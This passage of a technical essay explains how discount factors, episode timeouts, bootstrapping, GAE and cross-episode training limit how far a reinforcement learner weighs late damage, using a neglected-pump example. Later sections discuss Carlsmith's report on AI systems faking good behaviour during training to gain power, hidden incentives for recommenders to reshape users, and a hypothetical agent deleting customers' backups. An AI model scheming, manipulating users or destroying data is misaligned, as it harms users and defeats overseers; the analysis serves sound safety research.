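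Hyperbolic weights can also reverse a preference as the time to act approaches. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people take the money now, but if the same choice is a year away, many would wait the extra day. Similarly, a pump controller with k = 0.2 skips the service today, because the weight on the failure is only 5/9 of the weight on the gain, but prefers to do the service on any day more than five days ahead. It can therefore keep planning to service the pump next week and never do it. This can't happen with a constant γ, because the ratio between the two weights is always γ^D.

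Hutter avoids the reversals by tying the weights to the agent's age, so that the reward at step k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)) whatever the current step. At step k, half of the remaining weight lies within the next k steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. But it is very short-sighted at first, so the pump controller would skip servicing for its first 31 days and do it every day from then on.

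### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

A designer can also drop the weights and maximize the average reward per step over an endless run. A permanent loss of c per step then lowers the average by c, no matter when it begins. Losses from repeated shortcuts also count in full. A controller that skips every service gains 1 and loses 5 per day in the long run, and the 40-day delay only shifts the date of the first failure.

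However, a one-time loss, even of a million, doesn't change the average reward over an endless run, so an average-reward agent is indifferent between causing it and avoiding it. The average also doesn't account for when rewards arrive. Hutter gives the example of an agent that can collect a reward only once and receives (k − 1)/k if it does so at step k. The reward grows slightly with each step, so with no final step the agent waits forever and earns nothing. He also notes that researchers usually analyze such limits in environments where the agent can always get back to any state. In the real world, some damage, such as the loss of an arm, is irreversible, and that is the kind of damage that matters here.

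Blackwell optimality keeps discounting but removes its influence on the choice. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. For the shortcut, γ must be above (b/c)^(1/D), which is 0.96 for the pump. For any D, such a policy avoids a shortcut whose penalty exceeds its gain, even if the penalty occurs only once and so does not affect the average.

Lefebvre and Durand cite a proof that a suitable threshold always exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite. Hutter's waiting agent does not meet this condition because its reward depends on an ever-growing step count, and the best time to collect its reward keeps moving later as γ approaches 1. Even in finite problems, the designer has to find the threshold. Lefebvre and Durand lowered γ from 1 in steps of 0.01 until the optimal policy changed, which was feasible only because they had a complete model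 of ten states. For a penalty 100 times the gain and 100,000 steps away, the threshold is about 0.99995, and learning with that γ involves nearly all the noise and slow convergence that discounting was supposed to prevent.

### With γ = 1, the episode still ends

Most training combines a discount factor with a time limit. The penalty then has a weight of γ^D if it arrives by the last step, and 0 if it arrives later.

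In a 2,000-step episode with γ = 0.99, an agent will take an immediate gain despite a penalty 100 times as large if the penalty comes more than 458 steps later. Discounting is the tighter limit until step 1,542. After that, fewer than 458 steps remain, so the end of the episode becomes the tighter limit.

With γ = 1, costs within the episode no longer lose weight with delay, but costs after step 2,000 are still excluded. Li and colleagues' undiscounted agents learned to respect deadlines hundreds of steps away, all within the 2,000 steps. Leike's framework treats a time limit as a discount function that gives equal weight to every step up to the last and none afterwards.

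## Termination, truncation and bootstrapping: when values reach past the cutoff

A timeout ends the agent's interaction with the environment, but it does not alone determine how much later rewards count. A learner with a value function can estimate the rewards that would have followed and add this estimate to the rewards it has collected, so a penalty that would have come after the last step can still affect the update. Whether it does depends first on how the training code treats the state in which the episode stopped.

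### Two ways for an episode to end

The Gymnasium library signals to the learner whether an episode was terminated or truncated. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, define termination as an ending that depends on the state, where the agent has completed the task or failed at it and no further reward is possible. An episode terminates, for example, when a walking robot falls over. They define truncation as an ending imposed by an outside limit, usually on time, when the process could have continued. A limit of 1,000 steps truncates the episode if the robot is still walking when it is reached.

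Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* counts a time limit as a termination if it is part of the task, like the final whistle in a game whose rules fix its length. Some truncations have nothing to do with time, such as when a robot walks out of the area where its designers can let it operate.

Whether an episode's end is labelled a termination or a truncation can change what the agent should do. Towers and colleagues describe a car that has to complete a fixed number of laps as fast as possible. If the finish is a termination, the car may cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash, as in Hopper's photo finish. If the finish is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued, so it finishes somewhat more slowly but is safer after the line.

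### One term in the update

Suppose the agent has just received a reward r and reached state s′ when the time limit stops the episode. The learner can move its old estimate toward either of two targets:

y = r (the timeout counts as a termination)

y = r + γ·v(s′) (the timeout counts as a truncation)

Q-learning uses the first formula at a true ending and the second on all other steps, where v(s′) is the highest action-value estimate in s′.

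In the Last Moment problem, a jump gives a reward of 1 and then −1 on each later step, so staying in B forever has a value of −100 at γ = 0.99. The target for a jump on the last step is 1 under the first formula and 1 − 99 = −98 under the second. The best action on that step therefore changes from jumping to staying, even though the environment, rewards and episode length are the same.

Pardo and colleagues write the value of a state as the return up to the time limit plus the discounted value of the last state:

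v_π(s) = E[G_{t:T} + γ^(T−t) v_π(S_T)]

Leaving out the second term makes the time-limited return the objective, while keeping it makes the endless discounted return the objective, so that the time limit only affects how the learner collects data. In the shortcut example, a penalty that arrives after step T has a weight of 0 if the term is left out. If the term is kept and the value estimate is correct, the penalty has a weight of γ^D, the same as with no time limit. Bootstrapping therefore removes the cutoff from the time limit but not the one from discounting.

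In the extra term, v(S_T) is the learner's estimate of what the current policy would have earned from S_T if the environment had not reset after the timeout.

### How a single flag shortens the horizon

Until version 0.26, Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned one signal, `done`, for both termination and truncation. Many programs computed the target as r + γ·(1 − done)·v(s′), which leaves out the value of the next state at every timeout. The correct formula replaces `done` with `terminated`. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a version of Q-learning with a neural network) and found that only one handled the difference correctly. It then split the signal in two and rejected designs that would have let old programs keep running, because those programs would have continued to ignore truncation without raising an error.

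A single wrong variable can therefore lead a developer to train on a time-limited task when they intended an endless one. The reward function and discount factor look right, and nothing in the configuration file shows that penalties after the timeout don't count.

The mistake has been common in robotics. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once with PPO. They point out that the critic, the value function of an actor-critic method, can predict a reset caused by a fall but not one caused by a timeout, because the robot's observations do not include the time. They therefore bootstrapped at timeouts, and noted that popular implementations ignored the distinction. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that the same change brought significant improvements,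 particularly for two simulated robots that often reach the time limit.

*Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) still lists mishandled timeouts among the reasons why SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that learns from stored experience, had lagged behind PPO in this kind of training. The paper also describes a second possible error, bootstrapping from the wrong state. The simulator resets immediately after a timeout and returns the first state of the next episode, so the learner has to save the state from just before the reset and bootstrap from that. If it used the next episode's first state instead, it would credit a controller that neglected its pump with the value of a fresh pump, and the estimate would again leave out the damage. Correct timeout handling, better exploration and multi-step returns together raised SAC's performance to PPO's level or above on seven robots.

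### Two hours of hopping from episodes of 200 steps

Pardo and colleagues call the method partial-episode bootstrapping. They trained Hopper on episodes of 200 steps, about a second and a half of simulated time, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. In a separate comparison with 300-step episodes, the bootstrapping agent clearly outperformed standard PPO, including one trained on 1,000-step episodes.

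They found a similar result in a task without any terminal state, in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than standard PPO.

These results show that an agent can learn behavior that works far beyond the length of its training episodes. But hopping and pushing are both repetitive. The robot's posture in the second hour resembles postures from the first second, and a bad landing leads to a fall within a fraction of a second. The learner can therefore observe every important consequence within some short episode. The results provide little evidence about damage that takes longer than an episode to appear.

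### A trap beyond the cutoff

A small chain of states illustrates slower damage. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. The jump leads to B1, and the agent then moves through B2, B3, B4 and B5, one per step, with a reward of 0 each time. After B5 it enters a trap, where it receives a reward of −1 per step forever. The discount factor γ is 0.99, every episode stops after three steps, and all value estimates start at 0.

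Suppose every episode starts in A. An agent that jumps at once reaches B3 just as the episode stops, so no episode continues from B3. With bootstrapping, the target for B2 is 0 + 0.99·v(B3). Since v(B3) is never updated, it keeps its initial value of 0, and so do v(B2) and v(B1). Jumping therefore appears to be worth 1. The code is correct, and the target includes an estimate of what follows the cutoff, but that estimate is still the initial value the programmer chose. If the estimates had started at 50, v(B3) would still be 50, and jumping would appear to be worth about 49.5.

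Now let episodes also start in the later states. A run that starts in B4 reaches the trap after two steps and pays the first penalty on the third. The learner updates v(trap) toward −1 plus 0.99 times its own earlier estimate, so the estimate moves from −1 to −1.99 and eventually to −100, although no episode contains more than three penalties. The values then pass back along the chain:

v(B5) = 0.99 × (−100) = −99, v(B4) ≈ −98.0, v(B3) ≈ −97.0, v(B2) ≈ −96.1, v(B1) ≈ −95.1

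Jumping is now worth 1 + 0.99 × (−95.1), or about −93, and the agent stays in A.

Varied starting states do not achieve this without bootstrapping:

| Episodes start in | Target at a timeout | v(B1) | Value of jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | r | 0 | 1 |
| A only | r + γ·v(s′) | 0 | 1 |
| Any state | r | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Any state | r + γ·v(s′) | −95.1 | −93.1 |

The third row assumes that the seven starting states are equally likely, that the agent always jumps from A, and that it has no clock. Updates in the middle of an episode carry a little of the penalty back to earlier states, but each timeout moves the estimates toward 0 again. If the agent had a clock, jumping would be worth exactly 1, because the trap is more than three steps away.

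### What bootstrapping needs in order to carry late damage

In the last row of the table, the damage affects the value of jumping because four conditions hold:

1. Some training episode visits the states where the damage appears.
2. The agent's observation at the cutoff reveals that the damage is coming.
3. The reward function charges for the damage.
4. The value estimate is accurate enough to change the choice.

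Pardo and colleagues write that bootstrapping depends on reliable predictions, which normally come from sufficient exploration, but that short episodes from a fixed start may never visit some states. They recommend randomizing the initial states, as they did in their gridworld with two goals. With bootstrapping, the agent there learns to head for the goal worth 50 even from cells too far away to reach it within an episode's three moves.

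Random starts are easy to arrange in a gridworld. For the pump, the designer has to suspect that wear matters and then start some episodes with a badly worn bearing, which requires a simulator that models wear or a supply of worn pumps. A neural network can estimate the values of unvisited states from similar states it has visited, but this does not help if the states before the damage look harmless, as B3 does.

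An agent that observes the remaining time may not get the visits it needs to learn the value of a cutoff state, even if its episodes start everywhere. For this agent, "B3 with no steps left" is a separate state, and no episode continues from it. A lookup table therefore never updates that state's value, and bootstrapping adds the initial 0. Rudin and colleagues leave the episode time out of the observations. A designer who wants the learner to value consequences after a timeout has good reason to do the same, or at least to evaluate the last state as though time remained.

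The deleted backup does not meet the observation condition, because the state at the cutoff looks the same to the agent whether or not the backup exists. Pardo and colleagues mention stacking earlier observations and using recurrent networks as partial remedies for states that look alike. Such memory can help within an episode, because the agent can carry a record of the deletion up to the cutoff. But if memory is empty at the start of each episode, the agent can observe the deletion in one episode and a failed restore in a later one with nothing to connect them.

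Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for agents that learn from fixed records. In one of their examples, a first action decides whether the agent receives a reward at the far end of a chain. The learner gets only short segments of the records, which all begin after that action and stop before the end of the chain. The states in between look identical whichever action the agent took. No algorithm restricted to these segments can determine which action was better, even with infinite data and a perfect function approximator.

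Pardo and colleagues take the reward function as given, so their remarks do not cover the third condition. If the trap carried no penalty, v(B1) would correctly be 0 however thoroughly the agent explored. Suppose a company's monitoring records a failed restore only while the agent's job is still open. In an episode that starts after the deletion and runs until the restore fails, the agent would encounter the damage, but the learner would have no penalty to pass back.

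The estimate must be more accurate when the two choices are closer in value. In the chain, jumping is the worse choice once the estimate of v(B1) falls below about −1. The true value is −95, so a learner can underestimate the loss by a factor of 90 and still choose correctly. For the pump at γ = 0.99, the failure lowers the return by 3.3 and the gain raises it by 1, so an estimate that is too optimistic by more than about 2.3 reverses the decision.

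Ordinary timeouts stop the agent wherever it happens to be, including in states whose values it has barely begun to estimate. Pardo and colleagues suggest an alternative for training that begins near the goal and gradually moves the starting states further away. The designer can stop an episode as soon as the agent enters a well-known state and bootstrap from that state's value, for which the agent already has a good estimate.

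### n-step returns

A learner can also bootstrap before the episode ends. The n-step return adds up n actual rewards and then uses an estimate for the rest:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γ^(n−1) Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ v(Sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1, the n-step return is the one-step target. If n covers the whole episode and the episode ends in termination, it is the complete return that REINFORCE uses. According to *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a larger n assigns credit faster but increases the variance, while switching to the value estimate early greatly reduces the variance but adds bias for as long as the estimate is wrong. *SACn* (2025) likewise notes that this bias lasts until the value function has converged.

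Once the values are correct, the average n-step return is the same for every n. In the chain, a one-step return for the jump is 1 + 0.99 × (−95.1) and a three-step return is 1 + 0.97 × (−97.0), both of which equal −93.1.

The choice of n matters when the value estimates are wrong. If all estimates are still 0, the jump looks like a gain for every n up to 7. At n = 8, the return includes the first two penalties and drops to about −0.9, so the learner could discover the trap without relying on its value function. But an episode that stops after three steps has no eighth reward. A larger n reduces the reliance on estimates within the episode, but it can't add rewards from after the episode ends.

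### The λ in generalized advantage estimation

PPO usually combines many values of n through generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The advantage of an action is the amount by which its value exceeds the value of the state in which the agent took it. GAE starts from the one-step error

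δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ·v(Sₜ₊₁) − v(Sₜ)

which is positive if a step turned out better than the estimate and negative if it turned out worse. It then adds up the later errors with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the one-step error remains. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and the sum becomes the discounted return minus v(Sₜ). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives λ = 0.95 as a common starting point.

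Schulman and colleagues explain that γ and λ introduce bias in different ways, although the formula multiplies them together. The discount factor γ determines what the value function estimates, and a γ below 1 biases the result relative to the undiscounted total even if the estimate is perfect. A λ below 1 adds bias only if the value function is inaccurate, so it does not shorten the agent's horizon as a second discount factor would. In their experiments with a simulated two-legged robot, the best values were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ.

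In the pump example, suppose γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.95. If the critic can detect wear and predicts the failure correctly, skipping a service immediately lowers v(Sₜ₊₁), so the first error δₜ includes the full discounted cost of 3.3, which λ does not reduce. If the critic gives the same value to a neglected pump and a serviced one, the cost enters only the error at the failure, 40 days later. That error has a weight of (0.99 × 0.95)^40, or about 0.09, so a cost of 5 counts for only 0.43. This is less than the gain of 1 from skipping the service, so training favors skipping it, although γ alone would have been high enough to prevent that.

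With such a critic, the controller would service the pump only if λ were above about 0.97. In practice, therefore, λ shortens the horizon for exactly those late costs that the value function fails to predict. A developer who suspects that the critic fails to predict some kind of damage can raise λ toward 1, though this makes training noisier. As with n, raising λ helps only if the damage appears before the episode stops.

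At the end of an episode, GAE must distinguish termination from truncation, as the one-step update does. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast software for these calculations, stops the sum at both kinds of ending so that errors from the next episode cannot enter it. After a termination, it sets the next state's value to 0, and after a truncation, it uses a continuation value that the program must supply.

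Training data can also break off before an episode ends, because learners often update in the middle of one. In Rudin and colleagues' setup, an episode lasts up to 20 seconds and 25 steps take half a second, so a learner that updates every 25 steps divides a full episode into 40 pieces. It bootstraps at the end of each piece, and whether the code treats the timeout as a termination matters only at the end of the last one.

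### Learners without a value function

Basic REINFORCE has no value estimate to add at the cutoff, so its return always stops at step T. Some methods for training language models have the same limit.

Varied starting states do not help such a learner. In the three-step chain, every run that includes the jump has a return of 1 from that point, discounted or not. A run that starts in B4 reaches the trap, but its return of about −1 affects only the actions in that run, and the learner has no choice of action in B4, B5 or the trap. The penalty could discourage the jump only through a value carried from one episode to another, and REINFORCE stores no such values.

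Subtracting v(Sₜ) from the return to reduce noise does not change this, because v(Sₜ) is the value of the state before the action, so it is the same for jumping and staying. To account for rewards after the cutoff, the learner has to add the estimated value of the state after the last action to the return.

The loss from ignoring this state has no upper bound. In another of Nidadala and Guthi's examples, a greedy action earns a reward of 1 on each of H + 1 steps, but taking it even once leads to a final penalty of M. A learner that counts only the H + 1 rewards always picks the greedy action. With H = 9 and M = 100, it counts a return of 10, but the true total is −90, and the loss grows with M. If the state showed whether the agent had ever been greedy, and some of the data included the end of the chain, a bootstrapping learner could pass the penalty back to earlier steps.

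The remaining option is to let the episode run longer. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this with an extended step limit T_ext beyond the nominal limit T. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, the discounted rewards that are still missing from the return of any action before T add up to at most

r_max · γ^(T_ext − T) / (1 − γ)

The designer picks a tolerance and extends the episode until this bound falls within it. This method uses actual rewards, so it does not require varied starting states, observations that reveal the damage, or accurate estimates. The reward function must still penalize the damage.

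For the chain at γ = 0.99, extending each episode by 459 steps brings the bound just below 1. A jump on the third step then has a return of about −92, close to the true −93, and REINFORCE learns to stay in A. Each episode takes 462 steps instead of 3. That may be practical in a simulator, but a pump controller that acts once a day would need an extra 15 months for every episode.

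## Where training pressure ends when one episode can affect the next

The effects of an episode can continue after the code ends it. Suppose the pump controller trains on a real pump in 30-day episodes, and nobody replaces the pump between them. If the controller skips a service on day 25 of the first episode, the pump fails on day 5 of the third. The failure now happens during training, so the learner receives the penalty. Whether the penalty affects the decision to skip the service depends on how the algorithm links rewards in one episode to actions in another.

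### Two meanings of "episode"

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the designers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot, usually with a reward at the end. The incentivized episode is the period after an action during which its consequences can affect the training updates.

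The end of training sets an upper bound on the incentivized episode. In Carlsmith's example, training runs from January 1 to July 1, 2023. Nothing that happens after July 1 can affect an update, so training cannot reward or penalize an action for consequences more than six months later. The bound is tighter for later actions. If the last update comes at time U, only consequences within the next U − t can affect how training treats an action at time t. For example, if a pump fails 40 days after the controller skips a service, the failure comes too late to affect training if the controller skipped the service after May 22.

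The actual span may be much shorter than the bound, and it may also be longer than the designers' episode. A language model learns to predict text one token at a time. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the computation at one token also feeds into later predictions, and training adjusts it to help with those too. Carlsmith points out that it would therefore be wrong to call each prediction an episode and conclude that the model never learns to prepare for later tokens.

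Carlsmith counts a consequence only if it happens before an update and affects that update. A supervisor might produce the same update by predicting a consequence and rewarding the model in advance, but this does not lengthen the incentivized episode as Carlsmith defines it.

### One today or ten tomorrow

In Carlsmith's test case, the agent each day either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode. An agent that always gives soon earns 10 per day, while one that always takes earns 1. But taking earns 1 more today, whatever yesterday's agent did. In the shortcut's terms, taking gains 1 now and loses 10 one episode later.

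A plain policy gradient learns to take. Let p be the probability of taking, let g be the gift from the day before (0 or 10), and let the policy have a single parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). REINFORCE then changes θ by α(1 − p)(g + 1) after taking and by −αpg after giving. The average change is

p · α(1 − p)(g + 1) − (1 − p) · αpg = αp(1 − p)

The gift raises the return of whichever action the agent picks today, so on average it favors neither. The only remaining difference between the actions is the extra 1 the agent gets for taking.

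The update may still push toward giving on most days. With p = 0.1, g = 10 and α = 1, the agent gives on 90 percent of days, and θ falls by 1 each time. It takes on the other 10 percent, and θ rises by 9.9 each time. On average, θ rises by 0.09 a day. Luck and a large step size can therefore keep a learner giving for a long time, especially since the average push toward taking is almost zero when p is near 0.

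Carlsmith is unsure whether this conclusion holds if the agent doesn't know whether it has received a gift and each update depends on how far the reward exceeds expectations. A good day would then exceed expectations, and might reinforce the habit of giving that led to it. The conclusion does hold for REINFORCE, because subtracting an expected reward fixed before today's action has the same effect as changing g, and g cancels whatever its value. Yesterday's decision to give also gets no credit for today's gift, because its return counts only rewards received before midnight.

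If the return also included the next day's reward, weighted by γ, giving would do better whenever 10γ > 1, even if the designers still called each day an episode. On the last day of training, though, taking would do better again, because no update would follow the gift.

### A test for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested a version of this case in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They were concerned with algorithms that change their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if acting on it would improve performance but the learner does not learn to do so, and "revealed" if the learner does.

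In their test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, against its own previous action. Its reward depends on both actions:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The agent cannot observe its previous action. Because γ is 0, the formal objective contains only the current reward.

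A learner passes the test if it defects, because the researchers wanted a recommender that ignores the chance to reshape its users. For a pump controller, the same kind of cutoff causes neglect, so the designer would prefer a learner that fails.

REINFORCE with a one-parameter policy almost never failed. The cancellation above predicts this, because the reward from the previous step is again the same for both actions.

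### How Q-learning can learn to cooperate

Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning with γ = 0. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, even though it looks just as short-sighted because the target of each update is only the reward just received. Carlsmith reproduces five runs, and in two of them the agent cooperated on almost 90 percent of steps.

The agent estimates the value of each action as the average reward that action has earned so far. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But the agent explores with a probability of only 0.1, so it mostly repeats its previous action. Cooperation then usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection often follows defection and earns −1/2.

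The agent occasionally defects during a cooperative streak, which earns 1/2 and raises its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly, earns −1/2 each time, and the estimate soon drops again. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07. These values imply that about 7 percent of cooperative steps followed a defection and about 43 percent of defections followed cooperation. The agent must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back, so it was defecting on about 14 percent of steps, which is consistent with the observed cooperation rates of 80 to 90 percent.

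To get this result, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory in which defecting after a defection had earned −1/2, and they set the starting state to cooperation. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. They still saw persistent cooperation when they extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, but they did not prove that it lasts forever.

The result also requires that the agent can't see its previous action. If it kept separate estimates for each previous action, defecting would be better by 1/2 after either one. The backup example had the same weakness, but in this example the confusion makes the agent count a later loss of reward that γ = 0 should have excluded.

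### Selection among learners

Population-based training adds selection to ordinary learning. It trains many learners in parallel and, every set number of steps, replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. It also randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Researchers normally use it to find good settings, but because it also copies the learners' parameters, it selects directly among policies.

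Krueger and colleagues applied it to REINFORCE learners in the same game, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate, even though the learners still had γ = 0 and selection used only the reward on the interval's last step.

A policy that cooperates with probability q earns on average

q − q/2 − 1/2 = −(1 − q)/2

on any step, because it probably also cooperated with probability q on the step before. Selection compares whole policies, including what their own past actions left behind, so the most cooperative policy comes out ahead. The REINFORCE update compares two actions after the same past, so defection comes out ahead.

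This can work even with an interval of one step. Krueger and colleagues imagine five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One then switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so a copy of it replaces another agent. On the next step, the copy earns 1/2 and the original earns −1/2, so selection replaces the original with another copy, and the number of defectors stays at two. On the step after that, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so selection replaces a defector with a cooperator.

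To separate this effect from that of a longer horizon, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop that maximized the total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, because the reward from a single step doesn't include the benefit of cooperating.

They found a similar pattern in a prediction task where the learner takes no actions. The learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, but predicting above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict on the next step. Learners given ordinary training came to predict zero for both, while adding population-based training could lead learners to accept a larger error now for a smaller one later.

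### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to enter that copy gets the benefit, so cooperation no longer improves a learner's own record relative to its competitors.

In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen in learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning runs ended in mostly cooperative behavior.

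It did not work in their simulated news service, which has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them. With population-based training, a group of 20 recommenders became accurate faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The difference appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent, apparently because weaker ones could not exploit their effect on users.

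Swapping had no significant effect on these changes, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The copies become less alike as their users change, so a recommender moves to a service where different recommendations work best. Real environments with lasting effects are likely to have the same problem. A pump controller that moved to a new building every day would need to learn to run every pump, including some that were already worn.

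### What later work adds

The 2020 experiments use tiny policies and artificial rewards, and the Q-learning result depends on special starting conditions. The closest later work comes from economists who study pricing algorithms. In their studies, two learners play each other instead of one learner playing its past self.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, simulated pairs of Q-learners in prisoner's dilemmas and found the same kind of unstable cooperation. The estimated value of cooperating was usually higher than that of defecting, but occasionally fell below it. Both agents then defected until the estimated value of defecting collapsed, which happened almost immediately.

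Such cooperation may not be permanent. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) prove that, for a class of two-player games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, learners without memory of past actions end up at the uncooperative equilibrium if they keep exploring at a small enough constant rate. This took more than 10 billion periods in some of their settings. In their simulations, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation, except where defecting gained very little.

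Their proof does not cover an agent that plays against its own past, but it makes it plausible that the cooperation in the 10 runs was a long transient. They also show that cooperation cannot persist if the learner updates its estimate for every action, using the reward that action would have earned against the opponent's actual move. Such an update compares actions under the same circumstances, as REINFORCE does on average.

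Giving can be hard to learn even when the return includes the benefit. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards study agents that benefit from one another's unobserved actions, like a driver who finds a parking spot that a neighbor chose to leave free. In their grid world, all agents earn a larger collective reward if everyone unlocks a door, which requires them to share a key. None of the standard algorithms they tried learned to do this reliably.

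*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a later post by one of the 2020 paper's authors, proposes running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models. It explains that this is difficult because the test evaluates learning algorithms, while a finished model has to be told the goal in some way. If the model then cooperates, it may only be imitating far-sighted people in its training text.

### Training across episodes on purpose

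Some recent methods for language-model agents deliberately extend the incentivized episode over several attempts at a task. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, let an agent try the same task up to three times and write a reflection after each failed attempt. The return for an action in attempt n is

G = g + Σ γ_traj^(m−n) · g⁽ᵐ⁾

where g is the rest of the return within the current attempt, g⁽ᵐ⁾ is the whole return of a later attempt m, and γ_traj is a separate discount factor between attempts. They set γ_traj to 0.6, so the next attempt has a weight of 0.6 and the one after it 0.36. In Carlsmith's case, a gift of 10 would count for 6 and the agent would learn to give. The method raised success rates over ordinary reinforcement learning by 11, 14 and 19 percentage points on two puzzle games and a shopping task.

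*MAGE* (2026) rewards each episode for its improvement on the one before. With two episodes, no discounting within them and a discount factor of 0.6 between them, an action in the first has a return of R₁ + 0.6(R₂ − R₁) = 0.4R₁ + 0.6R₂, so the second episode counts for more than the first. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses a single reward for the number of times the agent completes a task within a fixed budget of steps.

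These returns span several episodes, but damage done in one episode may not carry over to the next. In Jiang and colleagues' method, every attempt starts from the same initial state, and only the agent's record of earlier attempts carries over. A controller trained this way could learn to explore in its first attempt, but it would not learn to service the pump for the sake of the second, because the pump is back in its original condition when the second attempt begins.

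### How strong the other routes are

A persistent environment has the opposite problem, because damage carries over into later episodes while the return in REINFORCE stops at the end of each one. In the 30-day example, the failure on day 5 of the third episode lowers the returns of the actions on the first five days of that episode, though none of them caused it. On average this penalty cancels out, as the gift of 10 did, and adds only noise.

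If the learner bootstraps at the cutoff, however, consequences that persist into the next episode can exert as much training pressure as any other reward. The next episode's first state is what actually follows the cutoff, so ordinary updates can carry the penalty back to the skipped service if the controller can observe the wear.

Selection among trained models is usually weaker. Carlsmith describes a toy setup in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developers then keep the agent that does best in the last game. If an agent could sacrifice early games to do better in the last one, this would favor agents that did so. But the developers select only once, and only from the strategies the agents have after 100 games of updates toward winning the current game.

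Population-based training has a much stronger influence on the policy than a search that only picks a learning rate, because it selects many times during a run and copies parameters directly. Krueger and colleagues' results depended on both the population size and the interval between selections, so we can infer little about an outer loop's strength from its presence alone.

Developers also apply selection pressure when they try several training methods and keep the one that works best, which Carlsmith calls "grad student descent". He considers this pressure weak enough, compared with gradient descent, to ignore when estimating how likely a model is to scheme. That seems right for small differences in behavior, since a developer makes a few dozen such choices while training makes millions of updates. But when a failure is visible, such as when customers complain that an agent deletes their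 backups, developers can change the reward for the next training run, and that one decision affects every update in it.

### An objection to the concept

A commenter under Carlsmith's post argues that the incentivized episode is a confused notion. By definition, we know only that consequences after training ends cannot affect training. Any claim that the cutoff comes sooner is an empirical claim about a particular algorithm, as the Q-learning result illustrates.

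The commenter also objects that we can know which events cause the updates without knowing what the updates encourage. If a designer rewards behavior that indicates concern for the distant future, training directly promotes that concern, even though every reward comes early. The commenter compares this to keeping x² small by keeping x small, and suggests the name "incentivizing episode" for the period whose events cause the updates, because those events create the incentives.

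Carlsmith partly anticipates this. He gives the example of a company that rewards a model for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit, and grants that pursuing long-term profit might then earn the most reward. He still counts such a goal as reaching beyond the episode, but admits that an exact definition may be tricky and leaves it to others.

The objection is persuasive against inferring a model's goals from the length of its episodes, but it does not affect the narrower claim about damage. If a bearing fails after the last update, the failure itself cannot have changed the policy, even if the designer has encouraged the policy to protect bearings in other ways.

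### What a reset removes

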